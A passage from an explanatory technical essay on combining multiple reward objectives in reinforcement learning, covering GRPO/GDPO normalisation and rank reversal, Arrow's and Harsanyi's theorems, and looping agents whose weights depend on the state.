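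*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to replies in a group that have the same total reward, and counts this as a flaw. GDPO often gives such replies different advantages. Suppose four replies are scored on three yes-or-no rewards with equal weights. Only the first reply earns the first reward, only the second earns the second, and the last two both earn the third. All four totals are 1, so GRPO gives every reply an advantage of zero. GDPO gives 0.13 to each of the first two and −0.13 to each of the last two, whose reward was more common. If the designer meant the rewards to count equally, the replies are equally good and should get equal advantages, as they do under GRPO.

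Liu and colleagues' example does not show this benefit. Two replies earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, and they say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. But each reply earns one reward and misses the other, so its two rescaled scores are equal and opposite. With equal weights the scores cancel, and every advantage is zero under GDPO too.

### Two replies that change places

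The next two results are derived from GDPO's formulas, not from experiments. The first uses two equally weighted objectives and two replies, x = (4, 1) and y = (1, 3). Their totals are 5 and 4, so a fixed weighted sum always ranks x above y. The table shows GDPO's advantages, before the final step, when the model also writes a third reply.

| Third reply | Standard deviation, first objective | Standard deviation, second objective | Advantage of x | Advantage of y |
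|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 4.58 | 1.00 | −1.22 | 0.13 |
| (2, 10) | 1.53 | 4.73 | 0.32 | −1.23 |

Adding the reply (10, 2) widens the spread of scores on the first objective, so after rescaling, a point there counts for less than a quarter of a point on the second. This favors y, which is stronger on the second objective. Adding (2, 10) instead favors x. The signs of the combined scores also change, so training makes x less likely in one group and more likely in the other, although the original scores of x and y are the same in both.

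Rescaling by correlations as well as spreads can cause a worse problem. Olaleye and colleagues study a method that removes the overlap between correlated rewards before adding them. When two rewards are highly correlated and have different weights, the effective weight of the less important one becomes negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens at any correlation above 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the rescaled rewards are 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores higher than a correct answer in the right format, which violates dominance within a single group. In their mathematics runs, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

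### Groups of two

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in groups of two, GRPO's advantages don't depend on how far apart the rewards are. The better reply always gets the same positive advantage, and the worse one gets its negative. The paper analyzes a single reward, but GDPO applies the same calculation to each objective separately. In a group of two, each objective therefore contributes plus or minus its weight times a constant, or nothing if the replies tie on it. This makes GDPO a weighted majority vote over objectives, so its preferences can cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

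For the replies a = (3, 2, 1), b = (1, 3, 2) and c = (2, 1, 3), this rescaling brings back the majority cycle, in which b beats a, a beats c and c beats b. With equal weights, the winner of each pair gets an advantage of 0.71. But if all three replies are in one group, each objective has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and every reply's advantages sum to zero. GRPO avoids the cycle because it adds the rewards before discarding the size of the difference, and these three totals are equal. Yes-or-no rewards also avoid it, because replies that differ on an objective always differ by the same amount.

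Groups of two are practical. *It Takes Two* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with groups of two kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of GRPO with groups of 16, using an eighth of the replies and 21 per cent of the training time. Using groups of two with GDPO and graded rewards would mean training on majority comparisons.

### What the cycle means for training

The training algorithm uses advantages to update the model, so they should not be read as the model's own preferences. A model trained on cyclic comparisons need not give cyclic answers when asked which reply is better. Training also averages over many groups. At any moment, each reply has one expected advantage, given how often the model currently writes the others, and ranking replies by that number cannot produce a cycle.

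The direction of training can cycle over time. Suppose the model writes reply a half the time and replies b and c a quarter of the time each. In groups of two, the expected advantages are 0 for a, 0.18 for b and −0.18 for c, so training shifts the model from c towards b. Once b is common, c does best because it beats b, and once c is common, a does best. The model could therefore keep moving between three replies that score equally under a fixed weighted sum. Many versions of GRPO penalize the model for departing from its starting point, which would limit this movement.

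Large groups remove much of the accident. As Vojnovic and Yun note, the standard deviation in a very large group approaches that of all the replies the current model would write to the prompt. The weights then depend on the prompt and the state of the model, and no longer on which replies the model happened to sample. For yes-or-no rewards, we can go further and find a fixed objective. If a fraction pᵢ of replies earn reward i, its effective weight is wᵢ/√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which depends only on the success rate for that reward. The weights therefore satisfy the integrability condition, and the utility function for one prompt is

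2w₁ arcsin √p₁ + … + 2wₙ arcsin √pₙ

A model that follows this function in small steps cannot go round in circles. As with stage-aware weighting, graded rewards offer no such guarantee.

### Rank reversal outside machine learning

Decision analysts have known about this fault for decades and call it rank reversal. Their standard example is the analytic hierarchy process, in which a person compares options two at a time on each criterion and the method converts the comparisons into scores. In the original version, the options' scores on each criterion sum to one. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), the systematic study of the problem began when Belton and Gear showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could change the order of the others.

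With equal weights, dividing each score by the options' total on that criterion puts the reply x = (4, 1) ahead of y = (1, 3) by 0.525 to 0.475. Adding an exact copy of x puts y ahead by 0.356 to 0.322, because the copy nearly doubles the total on the first criterion, where x is strong, so each point there counts for less.

Another common method rescales each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. On this scale, x and y tie when they are the only options. Adding (0, 1) puts y ahead by 1.25 to 1, and adding (1, 0) instead puts x ahead by 1.33 to 1. Both x and y dominate these extra options, so nobody would choose them, but adding one determines whether x or y ranks higher. *PEJWAK* (2026) tested for this effect by adding an option that every existing one dominated, and three pairs of the original options switched order.

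Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when someone is unsure which ethical theory is true, because two theories may score acts on scales with no common unit. William MacAskill and others have proposed giving each theory's scores the same variance before weighting them by how likely the theory is to be true, so that neither theory gains influence from its units. If the variance is measured over only the acts now available, the earlier table applies unchanged, with theories in place of objectives. Adding a third act can then reverse the order of two others, even though each theory's original scores for those two stay the same. Measuring the variance over all conceivable acts avoids this, but it requires deciding which acts are conceivable and how much each should count.

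Rankings of AI models on several tests can also have this fault. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the share of rivals they beat, averaged over two tests. Let x and y be models with the scores above. With no other entrants, they tie. If a model scoring (2, 0) enters, x has an average win rate of 75 per cent and y has 50 per cent. If the newcomer scores (0, 2) instead, the win rates swap. A developer could therefore move a rival down the table by entering a suitably chosen weak model. Averaging the original scores prevents this if the tests share a meaningful scale.

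### When the menu should matter

Sen objected to property α because a person can learn something about the options from the menu itself. He also argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. In one of his examples, a woman would rather accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea than go home. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she may sensibly go home, because she has learned something about him and so about what tea with him would be like. Sen also considered rules of conduct, such as never taking the largest slice of cake, which work like Erna's refusal to take the last apple.

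Rescaling by the group could have a justification of the first kind. If a reward model's units differ from prompt to prompt, the spread of scores shows roughly how much a point is worth. This supports estimating the spread from many replies, but it doesn't justify letting one reply in a group of three reverse the order of the other two. If the value of a point is already known, the third reply provides no relevant information about x or y.

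A small spread may also mean only that the replies hardly differ. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that falls slightly with each token of reasoning. When every reply in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by these slight amounts, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes them as important as the difference between right and wrong answers in other groups. The paper therefore subtracts the mean without dividing. *PersonalPlan* (2026) instead ignores an objective when its spread falls below a threshold, and never rescales penalties for invalid output. However, the effective weight of a rescaled objective still jumps from zero to its highest value when its spread rises above the threshold.

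### Normalizing against a fixed reference set

A designer can keep the benefits of a common scale by measuring each reward's spread once, on a fixed reference set of options, and reusing those values. The effective weights wᵢ/σᵢ are then constants. Similarly, for methods that rescale between a worst and a best value, *PEJWAK* proves that an option's score does not depend on the current set of options if the bounds, weights and directions of the criteria do not.

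If prompts differ too much to share one scale, the designer can measure a separate spread for each prompt before training starts. The weights then depend only on the task, so preferences within a task cannot cycle. This requires more computation. Liu and colleagues' mathematics training set had about 40,000 problems, so sampling even 16 replies to each would mean generating about 640,000 replies.

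A fixed reference also goes out of date. As a model improves, the spread of one reward may shrink while another stays wide, and the wider one can then have the most influence on the advantages, as readability did in the translation experiment. Updating the reference restores the balance but changes the objective. Under a scale from 0 to 1, new replies may also fall outside the old bounds. Clipping their scores to the bounds would make some of them tie with replies they dominate, so it is safer to let scores go below 0 or above 1.

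There is little evidence on how much a wider reference reduces performance. Olaleye and colleagues measured spreads over a batch of 32 replies instead of the replies to a single prompt. With two rewards, their method reached slightly lower reward in training than GDPO, and a control with three runs gave weak evidence that the wider reference was responsible. A batch still changes from step to step, so the experiment did not test a fixed set.

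The designer can't use a reference set to work out how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. The more the replies in the set vary in safety, the less each safety point counts after rescaling. If she knows what trade-off she wants, she can set the weights on the original scores directly. If she wants one objective to take priority, she can write that into the reward. Liu and colleagues did this by rewarding short answers only when they were correct, after finding that halving the weight on length barely changed how often models exceeded the length limit. With the new reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO, though more answers exceeded the limit. Such a reward depends only on the reply itself, so under GRPO's fixed weights the order of two replies stays the same whatever else is in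 the group.

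## What do the theorems of social choice say about weights that vary?

Social choice theory studies how to combine several rankings or scores into one, and two of its theorems apply directly to reward functions. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem limits rules that use only the order in which each objective ranks the options. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns weighted sums and provides the main argument for using the same weights in every task.

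### Arrow's theorem with objectives in place of voters

Arrow asked how to turn several people's rankings of the same options into a single ranking. To put his question to reward functions, let each objective rank the replies by its scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions on a rule for combining rankings. With objectives in place of voters, they are:

- Unrestricted domain. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of rankings, so the designer may assume nothing about which objectives conflict.
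- Social ordering. The result must be transitive and complete, though it may contain ties.
- Weak Pareto. If one reply scores higher than another on every objective, it must rank higher overall.
- Non-dictatorship. No objective may decide every comparison in which its scores differ. A rule that ranks replies by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties violates this condition.
- Independence. The order of two replies may depend only on how each objective ranks those two.

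Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates this as the claim that any rule meeting the other four conditions must give an intransitive result for some combination of rankings. Majority voting over objectives is the familiar example of such a rule.

Preferences can be intransitive without forming an outright cycle. Amartya Sen found that a rule can meet the other conditions and keep strict preferences transitive if ties don't have to be transitive. But Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule gives each member of some group of voters a veto. If safety and helpfulness both had vetoes, the rule would produce a tie whenever they disagreed, so it could never favor a large gain in one over a small loss in the other.

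Majority cycles are easy to find in real evaluations. HELM, a public set of tests, records several measures of each language model's performance. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats these measures as voters. Three models had the following results on formal logic questions (less time and shorter length are better).

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length in bytes |
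|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko's group searched sets of three measures and found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. Because they were looking for cycles, the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary choice of measures would produce one.

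GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes, although it is 25 percentage points less accurate. Every score stays fixed, and the cycle comes from a rule that ignores the size of the differences. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) argues that moral philosophers have neglected this source of cycles. They usually attribute cycles to values that change with the comparison.

### Why Arrow's independence differs from menu independence

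Menu independence holds the rankings fixed and changes which options are available. Arrow's independence holds the options fixed and changes the rankings.

The Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking, shows the difference. Suppose four replies, A to D, get 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third and 1 for each last. Safety ranks them A, B, C, D, while helpfulness and format both rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to A's 10. A developer then revises the safety reward, which now ranks the replies A, C, D, B. Safety still puts A above B, and the other two rankings have not changed, but B now has 9 points, so A wins. This violates Arrow's condition, although all four replies were available both times.

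Arrow himself added to the confusion by motivating his independence condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. The death removes an option but changes nobody's ranking. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, points out that the condition concerns changes in preferences, not the presence or absence of options.

A rule can satisfy either requirement without the other. If a designer ranks every possible reply by Borda points once and uses that ranking for all menus, removing a reply never reorders the rest, but revising the safety reward's score for that reply still can. Another rule might rank replies by safety when the number of replies is even and by helpfulness when it is odd. This rule meets Arrow's independence condition on any given menu, but adding one reply can reverse the order of two others.

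Rescaling rewards within a group violates both menu independence and Arrow's condition, if we restate Arrow's condition to say that the order of two replies may depend only on their own scores. In the earlier example, the order of the replies scoring (4, 1) and (1, 3) depended on whether a third reply scored (10, 2) or (2, 10). This violates menu independence if those scores belong to two different third replies, and Arrow's condition if they are the old and new scores of the same reply.

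Blin considers protection against dishonest voting the strongest reason for Arrow's condition. Under the Borda count, a voter can help her favourite by falsely ranking its main rival last. This reason has less force when reward functions take the place of voters, because their rankings aren't strategic. It regains some force if each reward function belongs to a different team that can adjust it to get its way.

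### What scores add to rankings

A weighted sum escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses more than rankings. Two sets of scores can rank the replies identically on every objective and still produce different totals. In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework to scores and asked how much information they must carry to make a difference. Okasha (2011) explains the method in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. One specifies which changes of scale preserve the information in the scores, then requires the combined ranking to stay the same under all of them.

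| What the scores mean | Changes of scale that lose nothing | Can a rule meet Arrow's other conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each objective | Any increasing change, separately for each objective | No |
| Sizes of differences, within each objective only | Stretching and shifting each objective separately | No |
| Sizes of differences, comparable across objectives | Stretching all objectives equally, shifting each separately | Yes, a weighted sum |
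| Levels, comparable across objectives | The same increasing change for all objectives | Yes, the worst score |
| Nonnegative amounts with a true zero | Stretching each objective separately | Yes, a product |

The second row is surprising because the scores there carry information about how strong each preference is, yet this information doesn't help. If x leads y by 3 points on safety, dividing every safety score by 300 reduces the lead to 0.01 without changing what the scores are meant to represent. We can shrink or enlarge the lead on every other objective in the same way, and shift each scale so that the levels also lose their meaning. A rule that must ignore all these changes, and that considers only the scores of x and y, can use only which reply scores higher on each objective. This is the same information as in Arrow's original problem, so his theorem applies again.

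Weights require comparable units, because stretching an objective's scale has the same effect as raising its weight. A weight of 2 on safety means nothing until we know how much safety one point represents.

Rescaling rewards separately for each task therefore changes the weights, even if the designer never touches them. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers a system that acts for several people with different reward functions. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change which policy, or way of acting, is best for her, so her behaviour cannot reveal the right scale. But the doubling can change which policy has the highest total across people. The paper shows that each person's rewards can be rescaled so that her worst policy in a given environment gets 0 and her best gets 1. Suppose a designer rescaled objectives this way and then added them. If safety could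 vary by 10 points in one task and by 2 in another, a safety point would be worth 0.1 in the first task and 0.5 in the second. The paper avoids sums and adapts voting rules such as the Borda count, which need no common unit but violate Arrow's independence condition.

When each objective has its own Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead on any objective means the same chance of being chosen. This seems to give the objectives a common unit, but the unit measures how reliably annotators pick the better reply, not how much the difference matters. A misplaced heading that everyone notices could produce a larger lead than a dangerous error that only a chemist would catch.

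A designer can also do without comparable units. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes a rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that gives priority to whoever is worst off. Applied to objectives, the rule ranks each reply by its lowest score. The designer must be able to compare levels, for example to say that a reply is less safe than it is helpful, but does not need to compare gains.

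Products work for a different reason. Multiplying every safety score by 10 multiplies every product by 10, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Exponents replace weights and determine how percentage changes trade off. If safety has an exponent of 2 and helpfulness an exponent of 1, a 1 per cent rise in safety is worth about as much as a 2 per cent rise in helpfulness. But the scores must have a true zero, because adding or subtracting a constant can change the ranking. With both exponents at 1, the reply (9, 2) beats (4, 4) by 18 to 16, but it loses by 8 to 9 if we subtract 1 from every score. Marks from 1 to 3 have no true zero, so this method doesn't suit them.

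### Do objectives count as voters?

Kenneth May applied Arrow's theorem to a single person's criteria in 1954, but some philosophers deny that it applies there. Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that a criterion, unlike a voter, can produce only one ranking of a given set of options. An election rule must handle any set of ballots because voters might have ranked the candidates differently. But once we fix three replies and a definition of safety, only one ranking of the replies by safety is possible. On this view, Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle rankings that could never occur.

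Arrow's condition concerns different rankings of the same options. A language model's new replies don't provide these, even if they eventually show every pattern of scores, because each reply is a new option. Related theorems, proved in 1976, avoid this problem because they need only one set of rankings. They replace Arrow's independence with neutrality, which means that if the objectives divide over x and y in the same way as they divide over z and w, the rule must treat the two pairs alike.

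The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes neutrality as a principle for societies because it would require the same verdict on a transfer from rich to poor as on one from poor to rich, if the giver objects and the receiver approves in both cases. The objection has less force against a reward rule whose only inputs are the objectives' rankings, because such a rule has no other basis for treating the pairs differently. A model that writes thousands of replies to one prompt may also produce enough variety for these theorems to apply. Hurley's argument is therefore correct about Arrow's own condition but does not establish that majority voting among objectives is safe.

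Okasha considers the same question for scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn had proposed that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that they could reasonably weigh these criteria in many ways. Okasha argues that Arrow's conditions are plausible for such criteria, so no rule is acceptable if only rankings are available. His solution, like Sen's, is to use more information than rankings, which scientists often have. In Bayesian statistics, for example, a theory's standing depends on its initial probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the evidence. Ranking theories by this product satisfies weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. But this leaves Kuhn's problem, because many rules now satisfy the conditions and the conditions do not select one. Designers of reward models have the same problem, since comparable units make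 a weighted sum possible but do not determine the weights.

In *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014), Okasha replies to criticism from Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga. He agrees that the difficulty comes from missing information but denies that the information is missing from the rule's input. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, considers criteria that award grades. If "good" and "poor" mean the same on every objective, ranking replies by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions, suitably restated, for an odd number of objectives. However, the median can miss improvements. Replies graded (3, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 2) tie, although the second dominates the first.

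Engineers have also disputed how far Arrow's theorem applies to their work. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, conclude that it has "only indirect application" to engineering design. The opposing argument is that the usual methods for finding weights infer them from someone's overall preferences among designs, and so assume the overall ranking that Arrow wanted to construct. Reward models also differ in whether their weights come from overall preferences. ArmoRM's gating network learned its weights from people's overall choices between replies, so those people had already combined the objectives, whereas a designer who sets weights by hand has to combine the objectives herself.

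### When a vote among tasks cannot cycle

Majority voting may avoid cycles if only some combinations of rankings can occur. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle if their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along one line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences for the temperature of porridge are an example. Gordienko and colleagues argue that measures of model performance are systematically related, so a designer need not prepare for every combination of rankings. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

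Weights that vary by task impose a different structure. Suppose there are two objectives, safety and helpfulness, and let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on helpfulness. If x leads y by d₁ on safety and by d₂ on helpfulness, where a negative lead is a deficit, its lead in the total is

wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂

This lead is linear in w, so it changes sign at most once as w rises from 0 to 1. Economists call rankings with this property single-crossing.

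When an odd number of tasks are ordered by safety weight and each option has the same scores in every task, the majority vote agrees with the middle task on any pair that task does not tie. If x beats y in the middle task, x also beats y in every task on at least one side of it, because x's lead over y changes linearly with the weight. Those tasks and the middle one form a majority. The middle task's ranking is transitive because it comes from a single weighted sum. Options that tie in the middle task cannot cycle either, because every task with more weight on safety ranks them in one order and every task with less weight ranks them in the reverse order.

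| Safety weight | Total for (5, 0) | Total for (3, 3) | Total for (0, 4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | (0, 4), (3, 3), (5, 0) |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 4) |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | (5, 0), (3, 3), (0, 4) |

In this example, (3, 3) beats each of the others in two of the three tasks, and (5, 0) beats (0, 4) in two. The majority ranking is the one in the middle row.

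A tester must compare every pair of options on the same set of tasks. Using a different task for each comparison can still produce a cycle with two objectives, as the options (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 4) showed earlier. The number of tasks also matters. With safety weights of 0.8 and 0.2, (3, 2) beats (2, 1) in both tasks, but (0, 4) wins one task and loses one against each of them, so it ties with both even though (3, 2) is better than (2, 1). A designer can break such ties by adding one more set of weights as a permanent casting vote, which social choice theorists call a phantom voter.

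The result fails with three objectives because the weights no longer lie along a line, so there may be no middle task. The three chatbots scoring (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) formed a majority cycle over three tasks that each favoured a different objective.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging each option's totals over the tasks can't produce a cycle, however many objectives there are. But Harsanyi's theorem shows that if the weights vary, this method has a fault that is harder to see than a cycle.

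The theorem concerns prospects, which are options with uncertain results, such as using a chatbot without knowing what users will ask. It assumes that each objective's preferences and the overall preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. These preferences must be transitive and complete. Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third must not reverse their order. If one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third must be better than the second, and another must be worse. These axioms imply that we can give each prospect a value equal to the average of the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

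The final assumption is Pareto indifference. If two prospects are equally good on every objective, they must be equally good overall. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the conclusion for reinforcement learning. The overall value V of any prospect p is a constant plus a weighted sum of its values on the objectives:

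V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p)

The proof for two objectives is mostly arithmetic. Suppose prospects z, x and y have expected scores of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Set the overall value of z to 0, and call the overall values of x and y w₁ and w₂. Take any prospect with expected scores of (0.3, 0.5). A lottery with a 30 per cent chance of x, a 50 per cent chance of y and a 20 per cent chance of z has the same expected scores. The lottery's overall value is 0.3w₁ + 0.5w₂, and by Pareto indifference the prospect has the same overall value.

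The same method works for any scores inside the triangle formed by z, x and y. If a prospect's scores fall outside the triangle, we mix it with other prospects until the expected scores fall inside. For example, a fair coin flip between a prospect scoring (1, 1) and z has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), and so does a fair coin flip between x and y. Half the value of the (1, 1) prospect therefore equals half of w₁ + w₂, so its value is w₁ + w₂.

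This argument doesn't depend on the task in which a score was earned. Pitis concludes that the aggregation is "necessarily context-free", with the same weights in every state and under every policy. Pareto indifference alone doesn't make the weights positive. For that, we must also assume that a prospect which is better on every objective is better overall.

Harsanyi's original theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes and allows every lottery over them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the theorem can fail without these assumptions and proves a version for reinforcement learning, where the set of possible histories may be infinite and an agent can bring about only some lotteries over them.

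The theorem also counts against weights that depend on the levels reached, if a lottery's value on each objective is its expected score. Suppose a designer multiplies safety by helpfulness. A sure result of (1, 1) and a fair coin flip between (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same expected score on each objective, but the sure result has a product of 1 and both results of the coin flip have a product of 0. If she ranks lotteries by their average product, she prefers the sure result, which violates Pareto indifference. If she multiplies the average scores instead, she values the coin flip at 1 and each of its results at 0, which violates the axioms of expected utility. Both rankings are transitive.

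### A fair coin between two tasks

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to face an arithmetic question or a question about household chemicals. A designer gives safety and helpfulness a weight of 1 each for arithmetic, but raises the weight on safety to 2 for chemicals. Chatbot P earns its safety point in arithmetic and its helpfulness point in chemicals, and chatbot Q does the reverse. The third row of the table adds 0.1 to all of P's scores.

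| Chatbot | Scores in arithmetic | Scores in chemicals | Expected safety | Expected helpfulness | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Improved P | (1.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.25 |

P and Q are equally good on each objective, but the designer prefers Q because it has the higher total, which violates Pareto indifference. Her preferences don't cycle, because she still scores each chatbot with a single number. But she prefers Q even to the improved version of P, which is safer and more helpful than Q on average. This waste comes from trading safety for helpfulness at different rates in different tasks.

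Rescaling one task's weights would not remove the conflict. If she multiplied both weights for the chemicals task by a positive number k, P's total would be (1 + k)/2 and Q's would be (1 + 2k)/2, so Q would still win. Only using the same exchange rate between safety and helpfulness in both tasks would remove the conflict.

Most people would probably agree with the designer that safety matters more when the question is about bleach. A defender of Harsanyi can accept this and say that the safety scores are wrong. If an unsafe answer about chemicals does twice as much harm as an unsafe answer about arithmetic, avoiding it should earn 2 safety points. Q then has an expected safety of 1 and P has 0.5, so the two are no longer equally safe. With both weights set to 1 in both tasks, Q's total is still 1.5 and P's is still 1, and the violation disappears.

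A designer can always give this reply, because she can multiply any score by its weight in that task and call the result the new score. Harsanyi's theorem therefore constrains her only if a point on each objective means the same thing in every task. Suppose a safety point stands for one injury prevented. Doubling its weight for chemicals then means that she would accept more injuries overall in exchange for fewer caused by chemicals. But if a safety point is only a mark that an annotator gave after reading one response, it may stand for different amounts of harm on different prompts, and varying the weights may correct for that.

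To tell these cases apart, the designer can imagine a reviewer who cares only about safety. If she prefers Q to P, the scores mismeasure safety and the designer should correct them. If she has no preference, the varying weights must reflect something else, such as a belief that helpfulness matters less in conversations about chemicals. That belief could equally be a reason to lower the helpfulness scores there. But if a reviewer who cares only about helpfulness has no preference either, neither objective justifies preferring Q.

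She might then reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, such as the assumption that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) studies a machine that serves people with different beliefs, and shows that an efficient policy may have to shift weight over time towards the person whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. If the people share beliefs, the weights stay fixed. This exception applies to objectives that represent different people, but not to safety and helpfulness scores computed with a single set of probabilities. Objectives that discount the future at different rates are another complication, and the main subject of Pitis's paper.

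A developer usually can't tell from a reward model's preference data whether its varying weights correct for differences in units between prompts or needlessly give up some of both objectives, because each comparison is between two replies to the same prompt. To find out whether the units match, the developer would have to ask questions that span two prompts, such as whether it is better to raise the safety score of an answer about bleach by one point or that of an answer about arithmetic. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also proves that a reward model trained on data pooled from several annotators can violate a Pareto condition with respect to their preferences.

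## What happens if the weights change in the course of a sequence of decisions?

A robot or software agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation, or state, in which it makes the next. If the weights depend on the state, they change as the agent acts. Whether this causes trouble depends on what the weights multiply. A designer can apply each state's weights to the rewards the agent receives in that state, or to all the rewards it expects from then on.

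### Weighting each reward or weighting the whole future

In the first design, the reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = w₁(s)r₁(s, a) + … + wₙ(s)rₙ(s, a)

The weights are part of the definition of the reward, so the agent has one ordinary reward function and maximizes its total over time. Its plans stay consistent because any better way to continue later would also have improved the original plan, which was already the best one. The agent can still achieve less of every objective than was possible because it trades them at different rates in different states, as Harsanyi's theorem implies.

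One reason to use such weights comes from robots that have to keep their balance while they travel. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) finds that the conflict between these two objectives varies with the robot's tilt. When the robot is nearly upright, too much effort on balance slows its travel, so the weight on balance should fall. If weights like these multiply the reward at each moment, they cannot make the robot abandon its own plans.

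The second design judges a whole policy, meaning a rule that specifies what to do in each state. If Vᵢ(s, π) is the total that policy π will earn on objective i from state s onwards, the agent in state s maximizes

V(s, π) = w₁(s)V₁(s, π) + … + wₙ(s)Vₙ(s, π)

Suppose there are two states, A and B. The agent can stop where it is or move to the other state, and it earns a reward only when it stops. Stopping in A yields (1, 3) and stopping in B yields (3, 1). In A the agent counts only the first objective, and in B only the second.

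| State | Objective that counts | Value of stopping here | Value of moving and then stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1 | 3 |
| B | Second | 1 | 3 |

In A, the agent plans to move to B and stop there. When it arrives, its weights have changed, so it plans to move back to A and stop there. It goes back and forth forever and receives no reward. Its ranking of plans is transitive in each state, but dynamic inconsistency causes the loop. Under the first design, stopping would give a reward of 1 in either state, so an agent with any preference for earlier rewards would stop immediately.

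The agent also loops with less extreme weights. If the favoured objective has weight w and the other has 1 − w, stopping in the current state is worth 3 − 2w and stopping in the other state is worth 1 + 2w, so the agent loops whenever w is above a half. If each move reduces the value of later rewards by 10 per cent, this threshold rises to about 0.55.

*Here, there and everywhere* (2026), a paper on control theory, studies the same fault in systems that change continuously. If each future self resets a preference parameter to suit its current state, the selves have different goals, even when they all discount the future in the ordinary way. Researchers in this field often treat the selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, a policy that no self wants to depart from given what the others will do. In the example, one equilibrium is to stop in A and move from B to A, and another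 is to stop in B and move from A to B. Either policy ends the loop, but the weights give no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Removing loops from a robot's plan

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) deals with loops of this kind in robot planning. Each region of the robot's map belongs to a context, and each context ranks the objectives in strict order of priority. For example, a self-driving car might put pedestrian safety first in a busy street, travel time first on a motorway, and avoiding rough surfaces first near roadworks.

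The method first computes a separate policy for each context, as if that context's priorities applied across the whole map. It then merges the policies, so that the robot follows the motorway policy on the motorway and the street policy in the street. The merged policy can send the robot round in circles, because each policy was computed without accounting for how the priorities change on the way to the goal.

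A checking algorithm finds the loops by placing a reward of 1 at the goal and working backwards through the merged policy. Any state whose value stays at zero has no path to the goal. A second algorithm repairs the policy using the designer's ranking of the contexts. It starts with the lowest-ranked context involved in a loop and computes a new policy for it and any contexts below it, keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If a loop remains, it adds the next context up and repeats the process.

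This procedure would stop the agent from moving back and forth between A and B. If A's context ranks higher, the agent still moves from A to B. The new policy for B is chosen given that the agent would return straight from A, so the agent stops in B with (3, 1).

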